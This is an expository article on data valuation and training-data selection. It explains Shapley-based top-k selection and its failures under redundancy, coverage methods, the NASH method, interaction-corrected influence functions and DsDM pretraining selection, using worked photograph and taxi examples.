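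Payment per output and payment by whole-model values can also differ when customers' requests don't resemble the validation set. Suppose one supplier's photographs produce all the correct dog labels and another's produce all the correct fish labels. If the validation set has equal numbers of dogs and fish, whole-model values give each supplier €50 of every €100. If 80 of every 100 customers upload fish, payment per output gives the fish supplier €80 and the dog supplier €20. The company could get the same result from whole-model values by giving fish 80% of the weight in the validation set. But if it pays before the model goes on sale, it has to guess what customers will upload. Payment per output avoids the guess but leaves the suppliers with the risk that few customers will need their photographs.

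Ignoring negative scores also overstates an example's value. The terrier by blue water had effects of −0.60, +0.50 and +0.40 on three predictions, for a total of +0.30. If the company ignores negative scores when it pays for each output, the terrier's supplier gets credit for 0.90, three times its total effect. Charging suppliers for harmful effects would correct this, but probably few would agree to it.

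Paying per output used to be impractical because scoring every output took too much computation. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, developed a method for image generators that takes milliseconds to find the training images that most influenced a picture, less time than generating the picture takes. They don't propose a payment scheme, and their scores would need some adjustment for one. The underlying score measures the squared change in what the model has learned around an output, so an image with twice the effect gets four times the score. The fast version is trained to reproduce the ranking of the images, and a ranking doesn't show how to divide the money. The score also can't be negative, because it measures how much an image affected the output, not whether it improved it.

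### Aiming the scores at the right examples

Gradient scores can still improve data selection if researchers compute them against well-chosen examples of the task. Gu and colleagues selected 5% of the available data this way and beat random selection by an average of 2.11 points with Llama-2-7B and 1.04 points with Qwen3-4B.

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the scores predict the effect of training. The researchers ranked a large pool of data by similarity to a set of target examples, divided the ranking into ten bands, and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each. With LESS, the loss on the target examples generally rose from the closest band to the farthest. With two methods that compared representations of the texts, the loss did not rise consistently.

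LESS gave the best results on three of the five tests with selections of 500 to 10,000 examples. Its advantage depended partly on how Nayak and colleagues used the scores. They went through the target examples in turn, each time adding the training example with the highest remaining score for that target, so a few targets with large scores couldn't dominate the selection. Ranking training examples by their highest score on any target worked less well. In DATE-LM, LESS did no better than random selection, which may be because DATE-LM used top-k selection, a newer model and a different pool of data.

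Lower loss on the target examples didn't always mean better answers. In the closest band, a method based on text similarity beat LESS on four of the five tests, although its loss was much higher. The advantage of gradient scores also shrank as the selections grew. With another pool of data, the simpler methods matched or beat LESS on the tests.

Zhang and colleagues report a larger gain in *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. They wanted a small language model to get better at Countdown, a number puzzle, but only 11.8% of the available problems were Countdown problems. When they chose problems by their last-layer gradients, the model needed 15 training steps to match the final accuracy it reached with random selection, which is 70% fewer steps. Much of this gain may come from picking out the Countdown problems, which a simple filter by topic could also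 do. They didn't compare their method with such a filter.

The last-layer version also makes selection faster. In the instruction-tuning tests, computing gradients took between 97% and 99.7% of the computation for selecting data with LESS and then training on it. Using only the last layer cut the time for computing gradients to about an eighteenth. A fair test would also include training on more randomly selected data, with the same total computation.

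## Why can the most valuable examples make a poor training set?

Suppose the company can afford to renew only ten licences. It has already calculated a whole-model value for every photograph, so the obvious plan is to keep the ten with the highest values. This is called *top-k selection*, here with k = 10. People use it with Shapley values, leave-one-out effects, influence scores and most other ways of scoring data.

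The ten photographs with the highest values also have the largest total value of any ten. The plan therefore assumes that the values of a set's members add up to the value of the set, or at least that a larger total means a better model. This is true if the amount each photograph improves performance doesn't depend on which others are present. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under this condition, choosing the examples with the highest Shapley, Banzhaf or Beta Shapley values gives the best set of every size.

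Training data rarely behave so simply. In the example with two similar terriers and a goldfish, the Shapley values were 6, 6 and 21 percentage points. The two terriers' values add up to 12, but a classifier trained on just those two does no better than guessing. The values of one terrier and the goldfish add up to 27, but the true gain from that pair is 30. The totals are wrong but in the right order, so top-k selection still picks the best pair. In a 2024 paper on data selection, Wang and colleagues asked when the order can be trusted.

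### Different utilities with the same values

Wang and colleagues imagine someone who knows only the Shapley values and has to say which of two subsets would train the better model, using any rule, including a random one. They score the rule by adding its worst-case probability of being right when the first subset is at least as good to its worst-case probability of being right when the second is better. Tossing a coin scores ½ + ½ = 1, and they prove that no rule can score higher.

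The most valuable examples can make a poor training set because very different utility functions can have identical Shapley values. In outline, the proof starts with three or more training examples and any two different subsets of them, neither empty nor the full set.

1. A utility function assigns a number to every subset. With 20 training examples there are 1,048,575 non-empty subsets, and the Shapley formula condenses all those numbers into 20 values. A lot of information has to disappear.
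2. To change the utilities without changing the values, pick any group T of two or more examples. Define a bonus that is 1 for a subset containing exactly one member of T, and 0 for every other subset.
3. When the examples arrive in random order, the first member of T to arrive earns the bonus and the next one loses it. Each member is equally likely to be first or second, so the gains and losses cancel and everyone's Shapley value for the bonus is zero.
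4. Because Shapley values are linear, adding any multiple of the bonus to a utility function leaves its values unchanged.
5. Now choose T so that the bonus applies to only one of the two subsets. Adding a large enough positive or negative multiple makes either subset the better one.

The two worlds with three clients, which had the same average values, are a small example of this. Their utility functions differ by exactly one third of the bonus for the group of clients 1 and 2.

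The theorem concerns the worst case over all conceivable utility functions, some of which are absurd. For example, the multiple in the last step may have to be so large that accuracy would exceed 100%. Tian and colleagues object that utility functions in practice come from real data and models, so the negative conclusion need not apply to them. That seems right, although the example of the three clients is plausible.

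The theorem also applies only if the owner knows nothing but the values. An owner who estimated them by retraining has already measured the performance of thousands of subsets, and could at least check the chosen set against those measurements. An owner who used KNN-Shapley would have no such measurements, because its formula gives the values without testing any subset.

### When good and bad examples are mixed

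Top-k selection works well when examples differ mainly in whether they are good or bad. Suppose the training set contains exactly k good photographs, and replacing a bad photograph with a good one never lowers performance, whatever else is in the set. Wang and colleagues prove that the k photographs with the highest Shapley values are then a best set of size k. No bad photograph can have a higher value than a good one, because the difference between their values is a weighted average of the differences in performance between adding one and adding the other to the same set. Replacing the bad photographs in any other set of k with the missing good ones never lowers performance, so no set of that size does better than the k good ones.

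The guarantee applies only when k is the number of good photographs. If the company has 500 good photographs and can keep only ten, the owner can learn from it which photographs to avoid, but not which ten of the 500 to choose.

A stronger guarantee holds for what Wang and colleagues call *monotonically transformed modular functions*. Under such a utility function, every example has a fixed weight, and the utility of a set depends only on its total weight and never falls as that weight grows. Choosing the k examples with the highest Shapley values is then optimal for every k.

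For example, in some classifiers each training photograph votes for its own label, with more votes the more it resembles the test photograph. Suppose the test photograph is the clownfish, and the goldfish casts 3 votes for "fish", the blurry clownfish 2 for "fish" and the terrier by blue water 4 for "dog". If votes for "fish" are positive weights and votes for "dog" are negative, the classifier is right when the weights total at least zero. The goldfish and the terrier total −1, which gives the wrong answer, while the goldfish and the blurry clownfish total +5, which gives the right one. The utility is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it isn't additive, but keeping the photographs with the largest weights is still the best choice.

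That argument covers one test photograph. For a picture of a dog, the terrier's weight would be positive and the goldfish's negative. Accuracy on both pictures depends on both sets of weights, and usually no single set can replace them. This is close to Tian and colleagues' explanation of why selection by overall accuracy goes wrong. They argue that doing well on the validation set requires training examples with different strengths, but top-k selection may choose duplicates or examples from a single class.

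Wang and colleagues tested the theory on several standard datasets, using 200 training examples and 2,000 validation examples from each. They estimated Shapley values from 40,000 measurements of utility, then compared top-k selection with 50,000 random subsets of the same size. On the original data, the Shapley selection was only slightly better than the average random subset, or worse, and it was far behind the best one. They then reversed the labels of some training examples. The more labels they reversed, the better the Shapley selection did relative to the random subsets, and with many wrong labels it came close to the best random subset or beat it.

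They used the same validation examples to calculate the values and judge the selections, so both the Shapley selection and the best random subset probably look better than they would on new data. This reuse doesn't as easily explain why the results changed between clean and mislabelled data. Tian and colleagues also found that Shapley selection improved as they added wrong labels to text data for BERT, a language model. This fits the early successes of Data Shapley, many of which involved finding bad data.

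An owner who doesn't know which situation applies can try a check that Wang and colleagues propose. It fits a monotonically transformed modular function to the utilities already measured for the Shapley estimates, so the classifier needs no further training. They tested the check on 200 versions of each dataset with different shares of wrong labels, and top-k selection generally did better where the fit was closer. Where the fit was poor, top-k selection's results varied too much to predict. Wang and colleagues are less confident about using the check to compare datasets from different fields.

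### Ten copies of the best photograph

Suppose the company has 110 photographs in 11 groups, each made up of ten copies of one photograph. Each group matches one kind of customer request, and the classifier handles that kind correctly if it is trained on at least one photograph from the group. Further copies make no difference. Handling one of the kinds correctly is worth 1 to the company, and handling each of the other ten is worth 0.9.

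The copies in each group share the group's worth equally, as the four copies of the clownfish did. Each photograph's Shapley value is therefore 0.10 in the most valuable group and 0.09 in the others, so top-k selection takes all ten copies from the most valuable group.

| Ten photographs chosen by | Groups covered | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Shapley values | 1 | 1.0 |
| Chance (average) | 6.9 | 6.3 |
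| Best possible choice | 10 | 9.1 |

The company would do six times better by drawing the photographs out of a hat.

This is a case of a theorem in *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (2026), a workshop paper by Kumar Kshitij Patel and three colleagues. For any k of at least 2, they construct a dataset on which choosing the k examples with the highest Shapley values achieves barely more than 1/k of the best possible utility. The utility functions they use are well behaved. Adding data never lowers utility, and returns diminish, meaning that an example never adds more to a set than it would to a smaller part of that set.

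Under those two conditions, a simple *greedy* method always reaches at least 63% of the best utility. It picks one example at a time, always the one that adds most to those already picked. With the 110 photographs, it would start with a copy from the most valuable group. The other nine copies would then add nothing, so it would take one photograph from each of nine other groups, which gives a utility of 9.1, the best possible. However, each pick may require training a model for every remaining candidate.

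The Shapley values here are correct. They add up to 10, the utility of all 110 photographs, and the most valuable group's share is 1, which is what it contributes. If ten suppliers had each provided one copy, paying each 0.10 would be a reasonable way to divide the money. But the values describe each photograph's share of the utility of a model trained on all of them. The owner wants to know which photographs to keep when most have to be discarded, and calculating the values more precisely wouldn't help with that.

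Leave-one-out effects are no better. Every photograph has nine copies, so every effect is zero and the owner has to pick at random. Random picks work fairly well with these 110 photographs, but Patel and colleagues show that they can fail badly. For ten picks, their example has 11 groups worth 1 each and 1,000 groups worth 0.01 each. Random picks nearly always land in the low-value groups, so the average utility is about 0.2, compared with a best possible 10.

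Patel and colleagues prove that drawing photographs at random, with probabilities proportional to their Shapley values, can fail too, even though it gives a photograph worth 0.09 almost the same chance as one worth 0.10. Suppose ten groups are worth 1 each and 10,000 groups are worth 0.01 each. The groups worth 0.01 have a combined value of 100, so on average ten of every eleven draws come from them. Ten draws give an average utility of about 1, although one photograph from each of the groups worth 1 would give 10.

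### Limits on redundancy

The problem in these examples is that photographs can replace one another. *Curvature* measures this redundancy. To calculate it, we divide what each example adds to all the others by what it achieves alone, then subtract the lowest of these ratios from 1. If the most replaceable photograph adds 10 points alone and 8 points to the rest, the curvature is 0.2. Curvature is 0 if nothing is redundant, and 1 if some useful example adds nothing once the others are present.

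When the curvature c is below 1, top-k selection achieves a guaranteed minimum share of the best possible utility, again assuming that extra data never hurt and returns diminish. Patel and colleagues prove a minimum of 1 − e^(−(1−c)) for leave-one-out effects and 1 − e^(−(1−c)²) for Shapley values. Chi and colleagues prove a minimum of (1−c)² for any semivalue.

| Curvature | Leave-one-out (Patel) | Shapley (Patel) | Any semivalue (Chi) |
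|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 47% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 22% | 25% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These guarantees are minimums, and actual results may be much better. They also depend on the single most replaceable example, so one exact copy of one useful photograph raises the curvature to 1 and removes the guarantee for the entire dataset, even if top-k selection would still do well. The formulas are therefore more useful for explaining failures than for predicting how well a particular selection will do.

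Chi and colleagues tried to observe the effect directly by blending the features of examples within each class until the examples were interchangeable. The average accuracy of models trained on Shapley selections fell from 0.738 to 0.595, and accuracy fell similarly for Banzhaf and Beta Shapley selections. They didn't measure the curvature, and the blending may also have removed information that any selection would need, so redundancy might not account for the whole drop.

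In eight small experiments, they also worked out the best possible order for adding the examples and compared it with the orders given by existing scores. Average accuracy was 8% to 24% lower with the best existing method than with the best possible order. On one dataset, the best existing method was random selection.

### Covering the basics first

The assumption of diminishing returns often fails at the start of training. A terrier adds nothing to an empty training set, but it adds 30 points once the set contains a goldfish, because the classifier then has two kinds of animal to tell apart. Patel and colleagues consider a harder case, in which a model needs several examples of a kind before it learns anything about that kind, and nobody knows in advance which kinds will be worth including. They prove that in this case no selection method, including the greedy method, can guarantee a fixed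 share of the best result.

These jumps become smaller once the training set covers the main kinds of input. Patel and colleagues prove this for a simple classifier that learns a cutoff between 0 and 1 by taking the midpoint between the nearest examples on either side. When the training set already has m random examples, the largest possible departure from diminishing returns is at most 4/m on average. For 100 examples, that is 4 percentage points of accuracy. In the abstract for a talk in NCSA's *Machine Learning Seminar* (2026), Patel describes a similar result for all "uniformly stable" learning algorithms, whose output changes little when one training example changes.

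They also looked for such departures in logistic regressions trained on a standard dataset and small networks trained on handwritten 3s and 5s. The largest ones they found shrank as the pool of examples grew. But they compared random subsets of each pool, some very small, instead of adding examples to a fixed core, so the experiment supports the theory only indirectly.

Patel and colleagues advise removing duplicates first, then making sure that the data cover the relevant kinds of input, and only then choosing by score. Someone could group near-identical examples and keep one from each group, or value whole groups or suppliers instead of single examples. Removing the copies from the 110 photographs would leave one worth 1 and ten worth 0.9 each. Top-k selection would then reach the best possible value, 9.1. Patel and colleagues didn't test the full procedure on a real selection task.

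### Redundancy without duplicates

Two different photographs of terriers may teach a classifier much the same thing, so removing near-identical files won't always be enough. In *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, Bai and Zhi (2026) analyse data made up of equally large and equally important groups, where one example is enough to cover a group. Every example then has the same Shapley value, so top-k selection amounts to a random draw. With ten large groups and ten picks, a random draw covers about 6.5 groups on average.

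Top-k selection can be worse than a random draw with real images. Bai and Zhi used a pretrained network to turn CIFAR-10 images into lists of features. They then trained a simple classifier on only ten images, just enough for one per class. The table shows averages over three runs.

| How the ten images were chosen | Classes covered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.3 | 54.1% |
| Highest KNN-Shapley values | 5.3 | 43.3% |
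| Highest KNN-Shapley value in each class | 10.0 | 68.2% |
| Greedy coverage, without using labels | 9.0 | 77.9% |

The highest values were concentrated in a few classes. Using the same values to pick the top image in each class raised accuracy by 25 points, so most of the problem came from how the values were used. The coverage method, which doesn't use values, did better still. It adds images one by one so that as many images in the pool as possible have a close match among those chosen.

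Ten images is an extreme case, and the problem shrinks as more examples are selected. In Bai and Zhi's experiment with artificial data in ten classes, Shapley selection was 61.5% accurate with ten examples, compared with 89.5% for greedy coverage. With 50 examples, the accuracies were 92.4% and 94.2%. The result can also change when groups differ in size, because a score that happens to favour rare groups may cover more of them than a random draw would.

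Coverage also has a serious weakness, because bad data can look like variety. Bai and Zhi replaced 30% of a pool of CIFAR-100 images with corrupted examples that had unusual features and random labels, and then selected 100 examples. When they used greedy coverage, 97% of the selected examples were corrupted, and the classifier did no better than guessing. Choosing the most typical examples avoided all the corrupted ones and gave 22.6% accuracy, compared with 15.6% for random selection. Discarding the less typical half of the pool and then applying greedy coverage to the rest gave 38.7%.

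Typicality is a much simpler score than a Shapley value, but the same approach would probably suit the company. It could first use low values to find photographs that are mislabelled or otherwise harmful, a task for which both theory and experiments support top-k selection. It could then choose the ten photographs to license from the rest, based on how well they work together.

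## Can scores for single predictions be combined to choose better training data?

The company could choose its ten photographs by checking which validation pictures each one helps. Photographs of two similar terriers mostly help the same pictures, so once the company has one of them, adding a goldfish photograph would probably help more than adding the other terrier. The effect table often shows this overlap, which is lost in the average values.

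Tian and colleagues turned this idea into a selection method called *NASH* ("non-linear aggregation of Shapley-informative components"), which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

### How NASH chooses

NASH starts from a Shapley value for every pair of a training example and a validation example, measured by whether the model labels the validation example correctly. For a selection M, the total support for validation example v is

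T_v(M) = sum over the examples i in M of (value of i for v)

Suppose the model gets v right once this total reaches some cutoff. Any further support is wasted, so the best selection takes as many validation examples as possible past their cutoffs. Finding each cutoff would require a lot of computation, so Tian and colleagues use a curve to estimate the chance that a given total is high enough:

score of M = sum over v of [1 − e^(−λ · T_v(M))]

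The number λ controls how quickly the curve flattens. The curve has this shape because accuracy often follows a similar curve as training sets grow. The method then builds the selection greedily, each time adding the training example that raises the score most.

With λ = 6, raising one prediction's total from 0 to 1/3 adds 0.86 to the score, but raising it from 1/3 to 2/3 adds only 0.12. Without the curve, both would add 1/3. The score would then equal the number of validation examples times the sum of the selected examples' ordinary Data Shapley values, because a whole-model Shapley value is the average of the values for single predictions. The greedy method would pick the examples with the highest values, which is top-k selection.

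### Three steps by hand

Suppose the company has five training photographs and can keep only three. Three show near-identical terriers, one shows a goldfish and one shows a clownfish. The validation set has four dogs, a goldfish and a clownfish. The classifier needs only one terrier photograph to label all four dogs correctly, but to label each fish correctly it needs the matching training photograph.

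| Validation photograph | Each terrier | Goldfish | Clownfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four dogs | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Goldfish | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clownfish | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *Mean over all six* | *0.22* | *0.17* | *0.17* |

Top-k selection picks the three terriers and gets four of the six validation photographs right. The next table shows how much each choice would add to the NASH score with λ = 6.

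| Step | A terrier | Goldfish | Clownfish | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Terrier |
| 2 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Goldfish (tied with clownfish) |
| 3 | 0.47 | – | 1.00 | Clownfish |

This selection gets all six right, but the result depends on λ. With λ = 2, NASH takes a second terrier before the goldfish and gets five right. With λ = 0.5, the curve is nearly straight, so NASH takes all three terriers. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, NASH beat ordinary Data Shapley over a wide range of λ.

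NASH can also choose badly if the terriers are useful only together. Suppose the classifier could label the dogs correctly only after training on all three terriers. It would then get only two photographs right after training on one terrier, the goldfish and the clownfish, but four after training on the three terriers. The Shapley values would be the same as before, so they can't be used to tell whether the cutoff for each dog is 1/3 or 1. NASH therefore works best when similar training examples can replace one another.

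### Does a cutoff exist?

Tian and colleagues assume that a training example never both helps and harms the same validation example. Under this assumption, the terrier by blue water may make the clownfish's label wrong or leave it unchanged, but it can never correct a wrong label for the clownfish, whatever else is in the training set. It can still help with other pictures. A classifier that copies the label of the single most similar photograph always meets this condition.

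When a model predicts numbers, the same training example can easily help or hurt a prediction, depending on the other training data. In the taxi model, if a new 1 km ride costs €2, the correct rate is €2 per kilometre. Adding the past 2 km ride for €3 helps a model trained only on the €4 ride, because its rate falls from €4 to €2. But it hurts a model trained only on the past 1 km ride for €2, because the rate falls from €2 to €1.60.

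Under the assumption, Tian and colleagues prove that random selections that get a validation example right have a higher average total than those that get it wrong, unless all the values are zero. They argue that a cutoff halfway between the two averages separates most of the right selections from the wrong ones. The cutoff works better when the averages are far apart and the totals vary little.

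The paper's estimate of how often the cutoff fails is doubtful. It gives an error of about 0.4% for choosing 400 of 2,000 examples, but its formula gives about 50% with those numbers. The proof also treats the choices of training examples as independent after fixing whether the prediction is right, although fixing the outcome generally makes them dependent. The difference between the averages doesn't rely on that step.

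They tested the assumption itself with logistic regressions on the Wind dataset, sampling 10,000 marginal contributions for each pair of a training example and a validation example. About 2.5 in every 10,000 contributions violated it for the median training example, and about 16 did for the worst. The rates are low partly because most contributions change nothing. If a prediction goes from wrong to right as 200 training examples are added, their average contribution is 1/200, or 50 in 10,000. Violations could therefore make up as many as one in twenty of the contributions that changed a label.

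### How well NASH selects

Tian and colleagues used 200 training examples and 2,000 validation examples from each tabular dataset. They also fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews and recognise paraphrases, and Llama-2-7B to judge whether one sentence follows from another. These language datasets had between 2,490 and 8,530 training examples, and a further test used 25,000.

In all the main tests, NASH had higher accuracy than random selection and ordinary Data Shapley at every selection size. In the language tests it also beat influence functions, TracIn and a method that divides a prediction into contributions from training examples. In the additional tests it usually did best. Tian and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't give the gains as numbers.

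NASH still beat ordinary Data Shapley when the researchers reversed up to 30% of the training labels. A mislabelled example tends to have low or negative values for many validation examples, so it rarely raises the NASH score. NASH also improved selection by Banzhaf and Beta Shapley values. It did poorly with leave-one-out effects and other values that give most weight to large subsets, perhaps because those values are noisier and are little help in deciding which examples to add first.

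The greedy step took about 53 seconds to choose 10,000 of 20,000 training examples using 5,000 validation examples. Estimating the Shapley values takes much longer. For the logistic regressions, Tian and colleagues used 500 random orders of 200 examples, which meant 100,000 rounds of training. For the language models, they replaced fine-tuning with a faster approximation. They say these experiments match the largest in related work in size, but the experiments are still far smaller than language model pretraining.

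They judged the selections by validation accuracy, apparently on the same examples they used to calculate the values. NASH fits its selection to each validation example separately, so some of its advantage may not carry over to new data. They also didn't compare it with methods that choose examples for coverage, which beat top-k selection by a wide margin in Bai and Zhi's tests.

### Greedy selection with influence scores

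This approach can also work without Shapley values. Dai and colleagues, whose rescaled influence scores did slightly better than the raw ones, also tried choosing examples one at a time. At each step, they compared each candidate's scores with the average scores of the examples already chosen, and added the candidate that exceeded the average by the most on any single validation example. This produced small but consistent gains in the average test result, from 44.3 to 44.6 with 5% of the data, from 45.6 to 46.0 with 10%, and from 45.7 to 46.1 with 15%.

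A different correction comes from Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*. They estimate the benefit of adding a group of training examples as

benefit = sum of the members' influence scores − ½ · Δ · H_t · Δ

where Δ is the group's combined change to the parameters and H_t is the Hessian of the target loss. Two copies of an example double the sum but quadruple the amount subtracted.

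In the taxi model, each extra copy of the 1 km ride for €4 moves the rate by about €0.20 towards the price of the new €3 ride. The table shows the estimated and actual falls in the loss on the new ride.

| Copies added | Sum of scores | With the correction | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.165 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.278 |

The correction removes more than half of the error in both rows. Heo and colleagues used it to greedily select 5% of about 270,000 instructions for each of seven tests, and then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

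| Method | GSM8K (school maths) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8 | 63.0 |
| Highest influence scores | 19.4 | 57.3 |
| LESS | 41.8 | 61.2 |
| RDS+ (text similarity) | 58.4 | 61.1 |
| Greedy, with the correction | 52.7 | 66.9 |

With the correction, the method went from much worse than random selection to the best on average, although text similarity did better on school maths. The influence functions and the data pool did not change, so the improvement is fairly strong evidence that overlap caused much of the failure.

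*Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) describes a similar failure. The thousand training examples with the highest influence scores all came from GSM8K and had prompts of similar length. Training on them gave 26.3% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 38.9% for random selection from a mixed pool. Using the same scores to select within separate groups of the data recovered much of the loss. Retraining on an identical selection could change the accuracy by up to 8.9 points, so small differences between methods in such tests may be noise.

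### Adding up datamodels for pretraining

Simple sums of scores had an important early success in choosing pretraining data. *DsDM* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) selected text using datamodels, which are linear functions that predict a model's output from its list of training examples. It averaged the datamodels for many examples of the target tasks and kept the k texts with the best average effect on loss (top-k selection), without adjusting for overlap between texts.

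They selected training data from C4, a collection of web text that they divided into about 217 million sequences. They estimated the effects with the gradient method TRAK on four models with 125 million parameters each, instead of retraining on many subsets. The targets were a mix of three tasks: reading comprehension, quiz questions and predicting the last word of a passage. They then trained larger models on the selected text and tested them on 15 other tasks. The table shows average accuracy by category.

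| Category (three tests each) | 1.3B, selected text | 1.3B, random text | 1.8B, random text, twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 54.4% | 54.8% | 56.4% |
| Language understanding | 60.5% | 61.2% | 63.1% |
| Reading comprehension | 33.0% | 27.1% | 29.3% |
| Symbolic problems | 9.4% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| World knowledge | 34.3% | 29.7% | 35.4% |
| *All 15 tests* | *38.3%* | *36.3%* | *38.3%* |

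On average, training on the selected text improved the model as much as doubling the training compute. Nearly all of the gain came from reading comprehension and world knowledge, the categories closest to two of the target tasks. When the researchers targeted only last-word prediction, the model did worse on world knowledge than it did with random text. Choosing the target tasks therefore has the same effect as weighting the validation examples in an effect table.

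The selected texts often looked unhelpful. The texts chosen for reading comprehension included a sofa advertisement that contained a question. Two standard methods that select text similar to a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, did no better than random selection overall.

### Small models as stand-ins

Engstrom and colleagues used small *proxy models* because computing gradients for the large model would have taken much more compute. This works only if data that help a small model also help a large one. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) tested this by training models of several sizes on ten datasets. Between models with 57 million and 760 million parameters, the squared correlation of the losses was 0.99 on C4 text and 0.97 on quiz questions, but only 0.65 on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. The smaller models used 175 times less compute. Models with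 fewer than 57 million parameters were less reliable on both quiz questions and SQuAD.

Khaddaj and colleagues also repeated the DsDM selection with proxies of different sizes. The data selected with each proxy helped the 760-million-parameter model, but the benefit began to shrink when the proxy used about a quarter of the large model's training compute.

Training settings can matter as much as size. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of preparing pretraining data. The researchers tuned the large model's settings separately for each dataset, as a company normally would. With ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75. Lowering the small models' learning rate raised it above 0.92.

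Their explanation also helps to show when the effects of training examples can be added together. As in the formula for In-Run Data Shapley, the change in validation loss after one training step has two parts. The first is a sum of separate contributions from each example. The second contains the interactions between examples and shrinks much faster than the first as the learning rate falls. Over a long training run, interactions can still build up through changes in the gradients.

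### Why a plain sum can still work

A sum of scores can be useful for selection even if it doesn't predict performance accurately. Wang and colleagues proved in their 2024 paper on data selection that choosing the k highest-scoring examples is optimal if performance always rises with a total to which each example contributes a fixed amount. Performance can rise more slowly as the total grows, as long as it slows in the same way for every kind of data. This may be roughly true of a large, varied pool such as C4, where even 1% of the sequences would be more than two million texts.

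Errors in the scores also matter less when the selection is large. For ImageNet, Khaddaj and colleagues report a rank correlation of only about 0.21 between the losses that datamodels predicted and the actual losses. If estimated effects had a correlation of 0.2 with the true effects, and both were normally distributed, the top tenth by estimated effect would still have an average true effect about 0.35 standard deviations above the pool's average. That gain is useful when selecting millions of texts, but such scores would be a poor basis for choosing ten photographs.

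Part of DsDM's success may also come from avoiding harmful text. When Engstrom and colleagues trained models on the texts with the worst scores for reading comprehension, the models did worse than those trained on random text. Many of these texts were incoherent but contained questions and answers, and the researchers compare them to mislabelled examples. Top-k selection is best suited to separating good data from bad.

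In *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how much more can be gained by considering interactions between texts. They briefly trained a language model on pairs of texts, recorded how far the loss fell, and used the results to train a second model to predict the effects of combinations. The second model usually predicts less benefit from a text if the selection already contains similar ones. The table shows average scores on 22 tests, with training texts selected from a pool that others had already filtered and deduplicated.

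| Selection | 412M model | 1.4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.214 | 0.295 |
| Scores for single texts | 0.223 | 0.303 |
| Scores that allow for interactions | 0.235 | 0.307 |

Scores for single texts provided about two fifths of the total gain for the smaller model and two thirds for the larger one. Selecting the data took about 7% of the larger model's total computation, including training.

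Another approach re-estimates the effects as the selection changes. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) trains a model on a random selection, estimates how adding a little more of each candidate text would change the target loss, adjusts the selection, and repeats. A text that was useful at first can therefore be dropped once the selection contains enough similar texts, but every update requires another round of training.
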